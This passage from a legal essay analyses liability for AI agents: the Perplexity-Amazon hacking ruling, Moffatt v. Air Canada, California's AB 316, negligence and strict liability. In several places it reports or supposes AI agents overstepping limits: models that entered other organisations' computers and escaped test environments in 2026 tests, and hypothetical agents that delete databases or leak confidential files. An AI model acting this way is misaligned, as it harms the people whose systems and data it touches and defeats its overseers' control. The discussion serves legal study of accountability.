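Smith first considered whether the Assistant itself could break the law. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization, and he took "whoever" to mean a person. However advanced the Assistant is, he wrote, it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". He cited a dictionary and a statutory definition of "whoever" that covers individuals and companies. (The definition comes from the firearms chapter of the federal criminal code.)

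He then concluded that the user, not Perplexity, used this tool to access Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity may have received screenshots and sent instructions, but those activities "by themselves" did not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

The remark about tools didn't decide the case, because Amazon had sued Perplexity, not the Assistant. After Smith ruled out the Assistant, two possible intruders remained, the user and Perplexity. Both count as "whoever" because the definition includes companies. To choose between them, Smith relied on the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *Van Buren v. United States* that to "access" a computer is to enter it, and on the fact that only the user's browser exchanged data with Amazon.

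If Perplexity had run the browser on its own servers and sent the user only the result, the Assistant would still have been a tool and would have shopped in the same way, but Perplexity's computers would have been contacting Amazon's. Smith's reading of "access" might then have favoured Amazon, because under that reading it matters whose computer enters. The answer in this case therefore depended on the finding about how the browser was set up.

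Smith did not decide whether the Assistant was autonomous in any of the senses philosophers discuss. He came closest when he said that it "cannot operate wholly independently", because it relies on directions from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers. The firm's cloud agent would not meet that standard either, since it did nothing until the manager typed an instruction.

The rule of lenity also gave Smith a reason to favour Perplexity if the statute was unclear. Under this rule, courts resolve real ambiguities in a criminal law in the defendant's favour, even when a company sues under that law. Smith warned that if Perplexity had been hacking Amazon, ordinary shoppers who sent the Assistant there might have been its accomplices.

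Earlier cases gave him little guidance. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook, with users' permission, after Facebook told it to stop. But the judges assumed without discussion that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers. In 2022 a district judge found that BrandTotal had not accessed Facebook's computers, because its browser extension only recorded what Facebook had already sent to users. The Assistant does more than record data, but Perplexity's servers do not connect to the websites the Assistant uses.

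The ruling is less convincing on the California law, which also covers anyone who "causes" a computer "to be accessed". Perplexity's servers tell the Assistant how to navigate the store, so they seem to cause at least some of the access. Smith accepted that California's definition might be broader, but his only answer was that it still concerns the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user. But two people can cause the same event, as when one gives directions and the other drives.

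### How long the ruling will last

Critics doubt that the location of the software is a good test. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that AI companies are moving agents onto their own servers, as OpenAI did when it gave its ChatGPT agent a virtual computer. Wu would instead ask whom the agent was acting for. If it was carrying out the user's request, the company behind it would normally share the user's permission to enter, but would lose that protection if it used the visit for a project of its own.

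Wu's test has the advantage that its answer wouldn't change if an engineer moved a program from a laptop to a data centre. The test also fits the idea of a derived goal, since it traces the agent's action back to the person whose goal the agent was serving. But Amazon never sees the user's instruction, so it would often have to guess who that person was. Wu replies that Amazon can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest of the evidence during a lawsuit.

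McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling as an improvement on the district court's. In comments on the same page, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, says courts are still unsure "who takes the legally significant actions online". He compares the case to one about a remote recording service, in which the court held that customers made the copies because they pressed the button. In a 2007 case, Ticketmaster won against a company that supplied ticket brokers with software and, as Goldman understands it, also passed their requests through its own internet addresses. Goldman suggests that an AI company becomes the actor if it helps its users enough, but that nobody yet knows how much help that takes.

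Smith wrote that the court was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". He left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, including tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. He also left open whether different evidence might show that Perplexity controls the Assistant enough to count as entering Amazon's servers. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the court decided only that Amazon was *unlikely* to succeed on the evidence so far. It did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had lost $5,000.

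Amazon asked a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the three judges had applied the wrong standard of review and that their ruling might "occupy the field" because there were so few others, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction Ruling* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September, so the August ruling stands.

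The lawsuit itself continues. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something untrue about what its own servers do. The accusation is unproven, but if Amazon proves that the servers do more than the judges believed, the same reading of the statute could produce the opposite result.

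Perplexity's success also puts its users at greater risk. If the user is the one who accesses the store, Amazon may be able to take action against the user, and Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Constantin reports that Amazon had just begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that access by an unauthorized agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

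### When nobody intended the break-in

In the Perplexity case, the shopper had asked for the visit, so it was easy to identify a person who intended it. During tests in 2026, AI models from several laboratories entered other organisations' computers without permission. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) asked former prosecutors and other lawyers whether anyone could be guilty of a crime for these intrusions.

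The hacking law is hard to apply here because it covers people who act "knowingly" or "intentionally". Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker there was no sign that the companies had directed their agents to enter another network. He thought it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies were trying to do this. Even if an agent acted intentionally, he said, its intention would be hard to attribute to the company.

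On a functionalist account, an agent might well have intended to enter another computer. It could have represented that computer as a source of something it needed, chosen a way in and tried again when the first attempt failed. But on Smith's reading, the agent isn't a "whoever", so its intention can't make it guilty. The term does cover an employee who started the test, but that employee may have intended only to run it. A company normally acquires a criminal intention through the people who work for it, so it may not have had one either.

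A prosecutor might answer that the employees intended the agent to complete its task and that entering the other computer was part of how it did so. The prosecutor would need evidence about what the employees asked for and what they expected, because people who intend an end don't automatically intend every means that someone else chooses. A passenger who asks a taxi driver to hurry to the airport doesn't intend the driver to run a red light, though that would be different if the passenger knew the driver's habits and said "do whatever you have to".

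Other lawyers see a possible case for recklessness, which roughly means knowing about a serious risk and taking it without good reason. Michael Zweiback, who used to head a cybercrime section in the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an agent escaped and caused substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, compared such a company to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could.

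Recklessness fits these cases much better than intention because it depends on what the company knew rather than what it wanted. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's offence of recklessly causing damage applies only to a person who first *intentionally* accessed the computer without authorization. A prosecutor could use the company's carelessness to prove recklessness, but would still have no evidence of intentional access. Other criminal laws may not have this requirement.

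A company's knowledge also changes over time. The first time a model leaves a test environment, the staff may be surprised. If they run the same test again without closing the gap that let it out, they will find it much harder to say they didn't know the risk. They still might not have intended the second entry, but a jury may infer intent when someone repeats an action whose result they could predict.

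For now, prosecutors might not charge companies that are merely reckless in creating AI models. FBI director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau should pursue people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", which would exclude recklessness. Attorney General Todd Blanche said more broadly that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law, which leaves open what counts as a violation.

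### The defence that the AI did it

Someone who sues for damages usually doesn't have to prove intent. Proving that the defendant was careless is often enough, so defendants have a motive to argue that the careless act was the machine's. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page where the airline said it didn't give such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, and Air Canada refused.

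Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that the airline had to take reasonable care to make the site accurate. He ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

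Rivers did not need to know how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada gave him no information about it. Proving that the chatbot was as independent as a human employee would not have helped the airline, because companies are usually liable for what their employees tell customers in the course of their work. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a wrong answer rather than a chain of actions that nobody had ordered.

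California has since barred the argument by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The statute defines artificial intelligence as "an engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy" and that can infer from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A system with very little autonomy can meet this definition, so a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the AI governs itself or can run for an hour without supervision. Unlike the definition, which describes a system, the defence that California prohibits is a claim about an act.

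AB 316 doesn't affect other defences. A defendant can still present evidence about causation (whether the AI's conduct led to the harm) and foreseeability (whether a reasonable person could have expected that kind of harm), and can argue that other people or companies were at fault. The statute also doesn't make anyone liable by itself, so the plaintiff still has to prove that the defendant was negligent or broke some other legal duty.

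### The deleted database in a California court

Suppose the cloud agent's firm is in California, spends $40,000 rebuilding its tax records and paying penalties, and sues the agent's developer for negligence. The developer's lawyer would like to tell the jury that nobody programmed the agent to delete databases and that it did so on its own. AB 316 rules this out as a defence, but most of the facts behind it can still come up in court.

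| Evidence | What the developer might use it to argue | Does AB 316 allow the argument? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody told the agent to delete the database | The act was the agent's, so the developer isn't liable | No |
| A colleague's script had already deleted the records on Thursday | The agent didn't cause the loss | Yes, this concerns causation |
| In thousands of test jobs, the agent never deleted anything that people needed | Nobody could have expected this | Yes, this concerns foreseeability |
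| The firm let the agent delete databases and kept no backup | The firm was at fault too | Yes, this concerns others' fault |
| The cloud provider carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation | The provider was at fault too | Yes, this concerns others' fault |

The arguments in the first and third rows, "the agent did it on its own" and "nobody could have expected the agent to do it", may rest on the same log. But the third-row argument also requires evidence about what the developer knew, and the firm can respond with its own evidence. Tests on copies of the firm's account might show that the agent deletes idle databases in six runs out of ten. The firm could also use the lawsuit to demand the developer's test results.

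American courts usually ask whether someone could have foreseen the general kind of harm, so the developer doesn't have to have foreseen the loss of this firm's tax records in particular. A developer that sells an agent with the power to delete files can probably foresee that it will sometimes delete one that somebody needs. So unpredictability is a weaker defence than it sounds, though it may succeed if the agent does something of a kind that nobody had seen before.

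The firm's own fault may matter more than what the agent did. California reduces a plaintiff's damages for negligence in proportion to the plaintiff's share of the fault. If a jury found the firm 60% at fault for giving a vague instruction and keeping no backup, the firm could recover at most 40% of $40,000, or $16,000. The developer's contract might also limit how much the developer owes.

Now suppose the database held a client's invoices and the client sues the firm. AB 316 applies to the firm as well, because it *used* the AI, so the manager's remark that the AI "acted on its own" is no defence. The remark may even help the client, because if it means that nobody was supervising an agent that could delete databases, it is evidence that the firm was careless.

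The cloud provider, by contrast, may not have developed, modified or used the agent if it only received the command and carried it out. AB 316 would then not prevent it from blaming the agent, though it would have the simpler defence that it carried out a command sent with a customer's valid credentials.

The useful evidence in these lawsuits concerns the agent's operational autonomy and capacity: what permissions it had, how often it stopped for human input, what it does in repeated tests, and who knew these facts. Nobody would have to show that the agent had reasons or values of its own.

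### The case for ignoring autonomy

One argument for a rule like California's is about incentives. If a company were less liable for a more autonomous system, it could reduce its liability by removing supervisors and approval steps, the safeguards most likely to prevent harm. The threat of damages can lead people who build and use agents to test them, limit their permissions and keep backups. An agent can't pay damages, and a judgment against it would give nobody a reason to take these precautions.

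Juries may also give the excuse too much weight. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's study blamed the user much less when the AI chose the means, though they were rating blame rather than awarding damages and heard no arguments from lawyers. If jurors react similarly, many defendants would gain by stressing how independent their systems are.

A third reason is that courts would find the stronger claims of autonomy almost impossible to test. A judge would have to choose between Frankfurt's account and its rivals, then test the agent against the chosen account. Courts can decide who was careless without doing either, and, as Popa argues, people can be responsible for a system whatever it has learned to do.

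The rule prevents a defendant from using autonomy as an excuse, but courts can still consider how much a system does without people. This operational autonomy is often central to whether someone took reasonable care, since leaving an agent alone with a hospital's records requires more care than leaving it alone with a shopping list.

### Harm that care would not have prevented

Critics can accept all this and still say that the rule leaves some victims uncompensated and a responsibility gap like the one that worried Matthias. AB 316 removes one defense, but a plaintiff suing for negligence must still show that someone was careless, and there may be no such person.

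American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a comparison that Judge Learned Hand made in 1947. A precaution is worth taking if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the firm's agent will destroy a client's records, at a cost of $200,000. The expected loss is 0.01 × $200,000, or $2,000 a year. If having someone check every deletion would cost $30,000 a year, the firm isn't negligent for doing without the checks. But if a nightly backup would prevent the same loss for $500 a year, the firm probably is negligent for not having one.

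The gap is therefore narrower than it first appears, because a simple precaution often exists even when nobody can predict what an agent will do. But some harms can't be undone. If an agent sends a client's confidential file to a competitor, a backup won't help. Suppose the developer had tested the agent thoroughly, the firm had limited its permissions sensibly, and the agent still found a way to send the file that no reasonable test would have revealed. The client would bear the loss under negligence law, though it might still have a claim under its contract with the firm.

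Strict liability would close this gap by making someone pay without proof of carelessness. Under common law, the keeper of a wild animal, such as Nelson's tiger, is generally liable for the harm it does even if the cage had an excellent lock. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued that strict liability should also apply to the development of some advanced AI systems, as an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would then have a reason to look for precautions that nobody has thought of yet, and to hold back a system if they couldn't find any. But strict liability would also discourage useful systems whose harms are rare and whose benefits go mostly to people other than the developer. This objection is much stronger for an agent that trims cloud bills than for one that could cause a disaster.

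The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The maker of a defective product must pay for certain kinds of damage even if it was careful, and a court can consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it was defective. But only individuals can claim compensation, and the directive excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes, so the firm would get nothing for its tax records. In many cases a maker can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, an exception most likely to apply to an AI's least predictable failures.

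The AI LEAD Act, a US bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would also treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers over defects. But Tucker reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI laboratories were asking for a "liability exemption", and that he opposed giving them one.

The law could also treat an agent like an employee. An employer usually has to pay for harm an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer chose and supervised that person well. A court would ask whether a competent bookkeeper would have deleted the database, and if not, the firm would pay. The court could answer this by looking at what the agent did, without deciding whether it had a mind.

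However, employers are generally not liable when an employee abandons the job for their own purposes. Wu traces this exception to an English case from 1834, *Joel v. Morison*, which distinguished a servant's errand from an independent "frolic". If courts applied the exception to machines, an agent that copied a firm's files to a server without being told to might be on a frolic, and the firm could again escape liability by claiming that the AI acted on its own. Lawmakers could avoid this by not applying the exception to machines. One reason to do so is that a victim can sue an employee who went on a frolic but can't sue an agent.
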